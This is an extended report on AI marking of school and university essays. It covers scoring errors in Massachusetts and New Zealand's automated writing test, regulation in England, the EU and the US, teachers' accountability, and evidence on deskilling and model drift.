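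Each summer, the state sends preliminary results to districts and gives them a period to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher in Lowell noticed scores that didn't fit the essays. ClassCloud, a company newsletter, says she taught third grade at Reilly Elementary. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

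ClassCloud adds that Crocker-Roberge later read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the AI had deducted points without good reason, for example when students quoted the passage without quotation marks. This needs better confirmation than a vendor's newsletter. If this is right, some of the deductions look more like a flaw in how the AI applied the mark scheme than a temporary technical failure.

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* says that Cognia investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, and that the matter was resolved in early August. The state said the error affected one or two students' scores, on average, in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district, so the average or one of the totals must be wrong or count something different.

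The error was rare, at about one essay in 540, but a zero for an essay worth six is a serious mistake for that student. *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* says that people check only 10% of the AI-scored essays. If that is correct and the checks were spread evenly, about 140 of the faulty essays would have been among the 75,000 that people saw. The checkers may have seen them without anyone realising that they had a common cause. An extra 140 disagreements would hardly change an agreement rate based on 75,000 essays, but they might stand out in a list of every essay on which the AI and the checker were four or more points apart.

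The Lowell teacher had an advantage over any statistical check because she knew the children and could see that a zero was implausible. She also had access to the essays while the scores could still be corrected. A state that releases only the scores, or releases them too late, loses this safeguard.

### New Zealand's writing test

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) looks for errors more deliberately. It uses what it calls Automated Text Scoring to mark its literacy writing test, one of the tests students must pass to get NCEA, the country's main school qualification. Students usually take the writing test in Year 10, at about age 14 or 15.

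NZQA's main reason for using AI is speed. In *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, NZQA says that AI marking and other changes returned results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024, which gave students who had failed more time to prepare for another attempt. It also told the NZ Herald that the system reduces the workload on markers, who are practising teachers, and lets them avoid marking in the school holidays. Unlike Texas, it doesn't claim to save money. In papers that NZQA released under New Zealand's freedom of information law, its chief executive, Grant Klinkum, wrote that he expected no savings in the short to medium term because of the cost of fitting AI into existing systems.

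The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) tested AI marking on about 36,000 students' work in 2024, while people still gave the official marks. A commercial model did the first live marking in May 2025, and NZQA's own model took over in May 2026. Each student writes two pieces, and the model gives each piece a score from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure.

People then re-mark the scripts where a mistake is most likely or would matter most. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, an independent review commissioned by NZQA, describe three groups:

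- about 5,500 scripts that the system flags for low confidence or a safety concern
- up to 1,000 scripts with very low or very high scores
- about 10,000 scripts near the pass mark.

Together they make up about 30% of all scripts. The markers don't see the AI's scores. Klinkum told RNZ (2025) that people would check scripts on both sides of the boundary and that the human mark would override the AI's. The automatic rescores in Texas help only students just below a boundary, whereas a check in New Zealand can also turn a pass into a fail. This is harder on some students but gives a fairer picture of how often the AI is wrong.

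### Which 80%?

The Post Primary Teachers' Association (PPTA), the union for secondary teachers, discussed AI marking at its 2026 conference. According to the Otago Daily Times, the conference paper quotes NZQA as saying that AI marking agrees with human markers at least 80% of the time. The paper calls this at least as good as agreement between people, but the 80% figure can mean more than one thing.

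In an internal email of March 2025, Klinkum put the AI's agreement rate in the 2024 pilot at approximately 80%. He compared this with three rough substitutes for human agreement, taken from other kinds of assessment: 87% for check marking of end-of-year exams, 83% for exams reconsidered at students' request, and 75% for outside moderation of schools' own marking.

He doesn't define agreement. It can't mean identical scores on each of the four criteria, because NZQA's report on the first live round puts that at 62% in the pilot and 64.9% in May 2025. It probably refers to whether a student passed. Klinkum also estimated how re-marking near the pass mark would improve the figure for a group of 50,000 students:

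| Scripts re-marked by people | Expected agreement | Results that would still differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 83% | 8,500 |
| 20,000 | 93% | 3,500 |

The first two columns are his, and the third is calculated from them. Much of the accuracy clearly came from human checking. Even with 20,000 checks, about one in nine of the 30,000 unchecked results would have differed from a human marker's. These estimates are rough. They imply that people would change the results of 30% of the scripts closest to the boundary and 33% of those slightly further out, which is odd because the closest scripts should be the most doubtful.

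NZQA's newer model agrees more closely with human markers. In May 2026, its score for a single criterion matched the human score 79.6% of the time and was within one point 99.8% of the time. The 79.6% figure measures something different from Klinkum's, so the two shouldn't be treated as the same result a year apart.

It is also less impressive than it looks, because most scripts in the checked sample got a 3 on most criteria. On one question, human markers gave 6,724 of 8,686 scripts a 3 for content. A program that gave every script a 3 would have matched them 77% of the time and been within one point 95% of the time. NZQA's model matched them 83.5% of the time. Its QWK for those scores was 0.77, while the program's would be 0, so the model clearly distinguishes better writing from worse.

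The same scores show some central tendency bias. For content, the model gave a 3 to half of the scripts that people had given a 2, and to 60% of those that people had given a 4. A second human marker would also have moved some of these towards the middle, but nobody knows how many. In the earlier *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) judged that the model agreed with human markers more closely than people typically agree with each other. They compared it with a typical QWK of about 0.6 from other research rather than with a second human marking of these scripts.

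The model's total score out of 16 matched the human mark 40% of the time and was within one point 84.5% of the time. On average, it was 0.29 points lower. Dong and Darr don't report how often the human markers reversed a pass or a fail, although that is the result students care about.

### What the review found, and what it left open

Dong and Darr conclude that the model is fit for continued use with human checks, which seems reasonable for NZQA's intended purpose. The model's separate scores for content, language and structure are less convincing. They correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human markers. The model comes close to giving one judgement of quality three times, so a student shouldn't rely on the separate scores to find out what to work on.

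The review finds that agreement did not differ substantially between groups of students. Human markers gave Pacific students lower average scores than other students, and the AI widened the gap on all four questions. The increase was small, at most 0.04 points per criterion, but its consistency is a reason to keep monitoring the gap.

The review's figures for marking agreement by socio-economic group can't be right as printed. It sorts students into three groups by the socio-economic barriers they face and reports exact agreement of 70% to 74% in each, but 79.6% overall. The three groups cover most of the scripts, so even perfect agreement on the rest couldn't raise the average that high. The group figures resemble those from the previous test round, so someone may have copied the wrong ones. A separate comparison of the same groups' average scores looks sound and shows only small differences,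 but NZQA should correct the agreement figures before citing them as evidence of equal treatment.

The main gap in the checking is the 70% of scripts that people don't re-mark. The checked scripts include many of the most difficult ones, so the model may well do better on the rest, but this is a guess. Dong and Darr recommend adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, possibly with two human markers each. This would add little work compared with the 16,500 scripts people already mark, and it would fill the gap, which Texas also has.

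Another of their suggestions is riskier. Because the AI and human scores agree so well near the pass mark, they propose either checking fewer of those scripts or letting the markers see the AI's score and review it. Checking fewer scripts would keep the remaining checks independent, but markers who had seen the AI's score would no longer be judging independently. NZQA also uses human-marked scripts to retrain the model, so if those marks partly reflected the AI's scores, the model would be trained partly on its own output.

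Good governance also has to be in place before marking starts. In March, ClearPoint published a technical review, *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026). NZQA said in its response that it was still finalising processes and governance for a model it used on students in May. ClearPoint's follow-up in August found that NZQA had largely dealt with the review's recommendations.

### The union's case and the plans for 2028

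The PPTA paper says AI helped to cut the number of human check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. According to NZQA, people marked every writing script in 2024, about 36% in May 2025 and about 30% in May 2026. There were 43 human markers in 2025. The number of markers has fallen roughly in line with the number of scripts they read, so the remaining markers don't seem to be marking many more scripts each.

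Accuracy aside, the union objects to the loss of this work because, it argues, marking teaches teachers what the standards mean and how students respond to a task, which they can't learn from a finished score. NZQA partly agrees, saying in its briefing notes that markers gain insights that can inform their teaching. Fewer teachers now get that experience.

The paper urges the union to reject full automation of high-stakes marking and to support a hybrid model in which teachers keep control. Some members are enthusiastic about AI marking, and many think it inevitable, but they want a teacher to remain responsible for the results. NZQA's approach to the current writing test is fairly close to the union's position, since experienced markers can overrule the AI, but NZQA decides which scripts those markers see. Schools that doubt a result can ask NZQA to confirm it, but a student's own teacher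 doesn't take part in the marking.

They disagree more about what comes next. The government is replacing NCEA from 2028, and the Otago Daily Times reports that the education minister, Erica Stanford, wants NZQA to be able to use automated marking by then, even for assignments that schools have traditionally marked themselves. In August 2025, Newstalk ZB's *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments* (2025) reported her saying that NZQA was confident AI could mark almost all assessments by 2028. Klinkum had been more cautious in March. He wrote that the writing test suited AI because its requirements were tightly defined, and that it was too early to say how widely AI could be used in ordinary exams.

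The review supports his caution. Dong and Darr say that each new assessment would need a redesigned model, suitable training data, and its own tests of accuracy and fairness. The union's concern about control is also stronger for school assignments, because AI would take marking away from the students' own teachers rather than from people hired by NZQA, as it did with the writing test. Official guidance is that teachers should avoid using AI tools to mark.

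Training data would also be harder to find. NZQA selected nearly 12,000 human-marked responses to retrain its writing model after one test round, while a teacher who sets her own history assignment may have 25 responses. To mark such assignments with AI, NZQA would have to either use a general LLM or make schools set the same tasks so that it could collect enough marked work.

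## Who answers for an AI-assisted mark in law and regulation

New Zealand's exam authority uses AI to decide the final mark for most writing scripts. An exam board in England would break the regulator's rules by doing this, because they require human judgement in marking. European law will allow AI marking but attach duties to it, and American law hardly deals with it. Whatever the rules, when a student questions a mark, a teacher or someone else at the school usually has to answer for it, and rarely anyone at the company that built the system.

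### England's requirement for human judgement

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all the exam boards and other awarding bodies it regulates to confirm that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) says this is because its rules require a human-based judgement in marking decisions, and because AI marks might be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain, which would be unfair when so much depends on the result.

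The first reason is Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes as "a person" who marks work or reviews marking. A more accurate AI would weaken Ofqual's second reason but still wouldn't be a person, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before AI could be the sole marker.

Ofqual doesn't count a program as AI if human experts set its marking rules and it can't go beyond them. The restriction therefore applies to an LLM but not to a program that gives a mark for the word "oxygen".

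It is less clear how much a person has to do. Williamson rules out AI as the "sole or primary" marker and calls the amount of human involvement needed for accountability a key regulatory question. Using AI only to check human marks clearly complies. The history teacher who approved 120 AI marks in one evening is a harder case. She made the final decision on every essay, so the AI wasn't formally the sole marker, but it is difficult to argue that she was the primary one.

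Ofqual revised its policy paper on 16 July 2026 and now gives more prominence to innovation and growth. However, its announcement, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, describes the regulatory approach as unchanged. In a blog post that January, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and marker training but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

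Some in the assessment industry want to move faster on AI marking. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, argues that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, so nobody should expect an AI to be perfect. It mentions a project that reached over 91% agreement with moderated marks, with people reviewing the low-confidence answers. The association, whose members include technology providers, doesn't define agreement, so the figure is hard to interpret. Its point about human markers is fair, but that supports testing AI against them rather than removing them.

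### What teachers must do with coursework

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, sets rules for GCSE and A-level coursework that teachers mark themselves. Its *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, in force since 1 September 2026, prohibit teachers from using AI as the sole or primary means of marking. Teachers must review all of the work and decide the mark by their own professional judgement, whatever the AI proposes, and they remain responsible for that mark.

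The rule caused a row in November. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) had already let schools decide whether teachers could use AI to help with marking, and prohibited only its use as the sole marker. The 2026 version is stricter, but Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), an Indian newspaper report based on one in the Mail on Sunday, describes the rule as new permission for teachers to mark with chatbots.

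Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's, a London school that bans AI marking, pointed out that teachers can use any tool they like and have had no training in marking with one. According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, JCQ replied that expert human oversight must remain in place. That doesn't answer his point about training.

A teacher who complies with JCQ's rule won't save much reading. Twenty essays of 4,000 words take more than five and a half hours to read at 240 words a minute. The AI can still draft comments or provide a second mark. The rule also doesn't specify whether the teacher must read the essay before seeing the AI's mark, so the mark could influence her before she reads the whole essay. She could more easily show that the judgement was her own if she had read the essay first.

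Students have some protection if a teacher marks their coursework wrongly. The school must tell them their marks before it submits them, and they can ask for a review by a competent assessor who had no part in the original marking. The exam board then moderates a sample. If the school's marks are too harsh or too generous but put the students in roughly the right order, the board can adjust them all. If the order is wrong, the board may impose the moderator's marks or ask the school to reconsider its own. Moderation is therefore better at correcting an AI error that takes two marks off every student than a large error on a single essay outside the sample.

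### Marking as a high-risk use in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating learning outcomes at any level of education. The lawmakers' stated reason is that such systems can determine the course of someone's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. The category also covers evaluations used to steer a student's learning, so it can include a practice mark used to choose what she studies next.

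Article 6 makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the decision. An example in the Act's preamble is a system that compares a teacher's finished marks with her usual pattern and flags anomalies. It is uncertain whether the exception covers parallel marking, in which the AI also evaluates the student's work. The exception never applies to profiling, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. An AI that judges a student's ability might be doing that.

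The Act divides responsibility between the provider, normally the company that develops the system, and the deployer, normally the school that uses it:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tests the system and states its accuracy and known limits | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and reports problems |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that a person can oversee it | Chooses overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
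| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Students | – | Tells them that the system helps to decide their marks |
| Risk | Manages risks and assesses whether the system complies | If it provides a public service, assesses the effects on people's rights before first use |

Article 14 requires the provider to enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

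Awareness of automation bias may not help much. The Greek teachers distrusted AI marking but corrected less of the harsh error when they thought an AI had made it. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. The history teacher might formally satisfy it if the software had an "override" button and the manual warned her about automation bias. She could argue more strongly from the school's duty to provide "necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time to read the essays.

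A school that tells its staff to mark with a general chatbot could take on the provider's duties. Article 25 gives those duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The school would then have to document and test a model it can't inspect. Lawyers may argue about whether pasting essays into a chatbot changes its intended purpose, but a school can avoid the problem by buying a marking product whose supplier accepts the provider's role.

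Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output contributes to a decision that significantly affects them and, they believe, has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to reconstruct how the model arrived at the mark, which nobody can do. If the teacher decided the mark herself, she can give her own reasons.

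None of the high-risk duties apply to marking yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to marking because Annex III lists it, and the later one applies to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either.

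### When a signature doesn't count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In the third, the law has to provide suitable safeguards. A final exam grade probably has significant enough effects for Article 22 to apply, but an ordinary homework mark probably doesn't.

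The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture", so that organisations can't avoid the rule on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off each one. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. For an essay, the relevant data must surely include the essay itself. So if a teacher approves an AI mark without opening the essay, the decision still counts as automated, even though the software lists her as the marker.

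A teacher who skims the essays is harder to classify. She has authority and competence, but a regulator couldn't tell from the number of marks she changed whether she had considered the essays. It would need evidence of what she read and how much time she had.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that makes the final decision draws strongly on the score. By analogy, producing an AI mark might be an automated decision if teachers nearly always adopt the mark. But a court might treat a teacher who has read the essay very differently from a bank clerk who has only a score.

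If a mark counts as solely automated, the student can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court required an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. A school that uses an LLM would struggle to provide such an account, and making sure that a teacher decides the mark is much easier.

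The United Kingdom has since relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make significant decisions this way more freely if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which students sometimes include in essays. For GCSEs and A-levels, Ofqual's rule is now a stronger barrier to fully automated marking than data protection law.

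Ofqual itself once interpreted human involvement broadly. When exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, it used a statistical model to calculate grades, and the model lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed. Ofqual told the data protection regulator that this wasn't automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers had supplied grades and rankings, but they couldn't change how the model used them. The government abandoned the calculated grades within days, so no court had to decide whether the human involvement was meaningful.

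### Secret scores in Houston

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI marking. Federal privacy law lets parents inspect a child's education records and correct a wrongly recorded grade, but it doesn't let them dispute whether the work deserved the grade. Anti-discrimination laws apply to schools that receive federal money, whether a person or a machine does the marking. Otherwise, appeals depend on state and local rules, such as the rescoring scheme in Texas.

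American courts are also reluctant to second-guess academic decisions. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should respect a faculty's decision unless it departs so far from academic norms that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". This standard may protect a professor less if she approved an AI's marks without reading the students' work, because she would be asking the court to respect a judgement she hadn't made.

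The closest precedent for challenging a secret scoring system comes from Houston, where the school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and the district used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. SAS treated the calculations as trade secrets, so teachers couldn't check their own scores, and the district didn't check them either.

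The district also couldn't easily correct a mistake. It had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's scores.

The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, let one of its claims go to trial. The Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public body takes away someone's protected interest in a job, and he found that teachers had no meaningful way to show that a secret score was wrong. He thought the remedy would be for the district to stop using secret methods to make such important decisions, and he didn't order SAS to reveal its methods. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

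The ruling is useful to students, but its reasoning about teachers' scores doesn't automatically apply to students' marks. It was a pretrial decision by one trial court and doesn't bind other courts. The judge also rejected the union's other claims. The ruling depended on the teachers' legal interest in keeping their jobs, and a student probably has no such interest in a single essay mark. She has a better argument if the mark keeps her from getting a diploma, since a federal appeals court held in *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981) that Florida's students had a protected interest in receiving one if they met the requirements. These constitutional rules generally don't bind private schools and universities.

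A school can correct an error in an AI-assisted mark without knowing how the AI works, as long as a qualified person can re-mark the essay from scratch. Houston could not correct teachers' scores this way, because nobody could recalculate them by hand.

### Universities' own rules

Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees, so universities in England have more freedom to decide how to mark. The Office for Students, which regulates them, requires assessment to be valid and reliable but doesn't specify who or what does the marking. Students who complain to the independent ombudsman for higher education can't challenge academic judgement, such as whether an essay deserved 58 or 62. A Wonkhe headline about AI marking calls this protection a "get out of jail free card" and suggests universities could lose it. That risk is clearest when no academic has judged the work.

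University policies often allow AI but try to keep that judgement human. *The Professors Are Using ChatGPT, and Some Students Aren't Happy About It* (Hill, 2025), a New York Times article, describes two American examples. Southern New Hampshire University forbids staff to use tools such as ChatGPT in place of authentic, human-centred feedback. Northeastern University requires staff to acknowledge their use of AI and check its output for accuracy and appropriateness.

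A student at Southern New Hampshire found out how her essay had been marked only because her professor accidentally posted the exchange with ChatGPT alongside the grade. The exchange included the mark scheme and a request for some "really nice feedback". The professor said she had read the essays and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. Both claims may well be true, but the student had no way to check whether the professor had read her essay. Under Northeastern's disclosure rule, she would have been told about the AI, but she still couldn't have checked this.

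### Whether the teacher takes the blame

Most of these rules put a person between the student and the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that the person nearest to such a system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. Elish compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

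One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light led operators to believe a valve had closed, when it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

The history teacher is in a similar position. Her school chose the product and gave her one evening to mark the essays, the company knows far more than she does about how the model was built, and her name is on the mark. Under JCQ's rule, a teacher is responsible for the mark even if she has never been trained to use the tool. The history teacher also doesn't have enough time to read the essays, even if she is told to exercise professional judgement.

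In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people often can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. He would require institutions to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. A school could test this by inserting deliberately wrong marks and checking whether reviewers catch them.

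The case for naming a person is that students need someone to appeal to. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got their mark. He also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. An examiner can explain what she credited, and a second examiner can disagree with her, whereas an LLM's explanation may have little to do with the mark. In an article for Tes, Ofqual's chief regulator also says that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work.

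The two arguments are compatible, because Elish is concerned with who gets blamed for a failure and Bauckham with who can explain and correct a mark. A student can have a named teacher to appeal to without that teacher taking all the blame for a bad product or an impossible deadline. The EU's division of duties is better for this because the company and the school each have their own obligations. England's coursework rules also divide responsibility to some extent, because they make the head of the school responsible for arranging for staff to mark work according to the boards' instructions. A head who gives a teacher only one evening to approve 120 marks should have to answer for that.

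### The record that lets a teacher defend a mark

A teacher can't produce a record of how an LLM reached its mark, but she can record how she reached hers. Five entries cover most of what a student, a moderator or a regulator would ask:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Product, model version if known, and date | Which system she used, and whether it changed partway through the class |
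| Mark scheme and exact instructions to the AI | Whether the AI had the same instructions for every student |
| The AI's mark and comment, unedited | What part the AI played |
| The teacher's own mark, with the time she saved it | Whether she judged the work before she saw the AI's mark |
| The final mark, with a reason | Why she kept or changed her mark |

Suppose the history teacher had read the boy's essay and saved a mark of 13 before seeing the AI's 11. She then looked at the essay again and kept her 13, noting that his paragraph on alliances explained how they spread the war. When his father asked why he hadn't got 14, she could show him that paragraph and what it still lacked, without having to explain the AI's 11.

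Many systems would ask a teacher for a reason only if she changed the AI's mark. That makes agreeing with the AI the quickest option, which is a bad incentive when she is tired. Requiring a one-line reason for every mark removes that incentive. For coursework this takes little extra effort, because JCQ already expects teachers to annotate students' work to show how and why they awarded the marks.

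Teachers should write the reason for each mark in their own words when they decide the mark. If a teacher asks a chatbot to write the reason after a complaint arrives, it will produce something plausible whether or not anyone read the essay. Schools should also save the model version and instructions when the essay is marked, because the company may have replaced the model by the time of a complaint.

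JCQ requires schools to keep marked coursework until the deadline for a review of moderation has passed or any appeal is over, and it makes sense to keep the marking record for at least as long. Students may also be entitled to see some of that record. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data. An AI's comments, and a teacher's note on why she disagreed with them, are probably the student's personal data too.

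## Whether teachers' control weakens as AI improves

A teacher who saved her own mark before seeing the AI's can defend it to a parent if she is still good at judging the work. The concern is that as AI marking gets better and more common, teachers will lose this skill and become less able to notice and change wrong marks, while remaining answerable for them.

This is a claim about the share of wrong marks that teachers correct, not about how many wrong marks students get. If an AI gets a proportion $e$ of marks wrong and the teacher corrects a share $c$ of those, then

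$$\text{wrong marks that reach students} = e\,(1 - c)$$

Some invented figures for 1,000 essays show how the two can come apart:

| | Wrong AI marks | Corrected by the teacher | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Newer system | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The students are better off with the newer system, even though the teacher now corrects a tenth of the errors instead of half. So teachers' control could weaken even as error rates fall, without leaving students worse off on average. But the 18 students whose marks are still wrong depend on a teacher who rarely catches such errors.

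Rare errors are harder to find by sampling, and a teacher who has approved 500 correct marks in a row has little reason to read the next essay closely. The claim that teachers' control weakens as AI improves also rests on four other mechanisms, for which the evidence is uneven.

### Losing the skill of marking

Williamson warns that if AI replaced human marking on a large scale, far fewer teachers would work as examiners. Fewer would then bring what they learned from examining back to their classrooms, and exam boards would have fewer experts to call on if the AI failed during a marking season. Schools could train teachers in assessment some other way, but she worries this training might lose priority and funding once nobody had to pay teachers to mark. Her warning is an argument rather than an empirical finding. New Zealand has already cut its check markers by about two-thirds, but nobody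 seems to have tested whether the teachers who stopped marking are now worse at judging writing.

No study seems to have measured teachers' marking before and after they left it to AI. The closest to direct evidence is teachers' own accounts. In *Relief or displacement?* (2025), a teacher who had used AI to help with grading sometimes preferred to grade alone, because grading was usually the only time they had to pay attention to information about their students. Knowing the children helped the Massachusetts teacher spot the faulty scores, so a teacher who leaves marking to AI could keep her marking skill but lose the knowledge of her students that helps her catch wrong marks.

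Most of the evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study from Poland that measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could explain the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

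A Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recorded 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
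|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the 95% interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

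The evidence for skill loss comes from medicine, where it is mixed, and it is hard to know how far it applies to marking. The doctors kept examining every patient themselves, with the AI's help. A teacher who approves marks without reading the essays gets much less practice, so she might lose more skill than they did. But most teachers would still read students' work in lessons, and judging an argument is a different skill from spotting a growth on a moving image.

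### When AI also writes the mark scheme

The human marks in an audit are less independent if AI also wrote the question and the mark scheme, because the human marker is then applying the AI's criteria for a good answer. If a chatbot's mark scheme for the war essay leaves out Serbia, the AI will give no credit for a paragraph on Serbia, and neither will a conscientious colleague who follows the scheme, so their marks will agree. If AI writes the feedback too, the comment will match the mark and the scheme, and a teacher checking the paperwork will find no inconsistency.

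Two courses provide a little direct evidence that such faults occur. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course in which AI wrote the learning sheets and marked weekly tests against a solution. The AI passed answers it was unsure about to the instructor. Some answer keys failed in recurring ways, which led to extra checks in the AI's marking instructions.

The second course used exams in which students answered an AI's questions in a chat, and an AI graded the conversation. For *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), researchers had Claude Fable 5 regrade 41 of these exams using a new method, and it agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time. GPT-5.2, which had given the original grades, did no better when the researchers reran it with the new method, so the problem was the grading method, not the model. The original method graded each conversation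 as it went along, and it apparently gave too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-up questions, which had supplied part of the answer.

Both researchers also graded ten of the exams without seeing the AI's grades. They agreed exactly on six. The one who developed the marking criteria gave grades similar to those from the second round of AI grading, and the other was more lenient. They differed mainly over how strictly to reward knowledge that students showed without prompting, which a course's teachers have to decide for themselves.

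People found the fault in both courses, so neither course is evidence that teachers lose the ability to find faults. That claim still rests on argument. A teacher can easily guard against such a loss by writing down what a good answer needs before she asks a chatbot for a mark scheme. Yao (2026), in *What Does the Credential Still Certify?*, similarly advises that when universities set rules for students' use of AI, they should start from what a course claims to certify and only then decide what AI may do.

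### Models that change between one class and the next

A vendor's newer model can score the same essays differently from the one it replaces. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. The LLMs included five pairs made up of an older and a newer version or generation of the same model. In all five, the newer model was harsher or more generous by more than chance could explain. The largest shift was 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. A school that changed versions between two years could have seen its results drop by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well.

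One of the 12 models also became unavailable during the study. Its provider classified it as a legacy model after it had scored the Portuguese essays, and all 12 of Sunkavalli's test requests to it then failed. A department that had marked with this model would no longer be able to rerun it on an essay whose mark was disputed.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. It reached every model through the same online platform, so changes in the platform's software may account for part of the shifts. But a teacher faces the same combination of model and software. A simple check, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions, revealed four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100 essays.

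A new model can also respond differently to a department's old instructions. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), adding the sentence "never give partial credit" made two of three models stop grading. On a second exam, a stern preamble made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. The full title of *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes this agreement as "specific to model, prompt and institution", so a department needs to repeat its audit after an update.

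A teacher who finds a recurring mistake in an AI's marking can still change the mark, rewrite her instructions or stop using the product. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How should AI knowledge be governed?* that educators can't correct recurring mistakes in an AI and have to wait for the company to retrain the model. That is a fair description of a chatbot that students consult alone, but it is too strong for marking.

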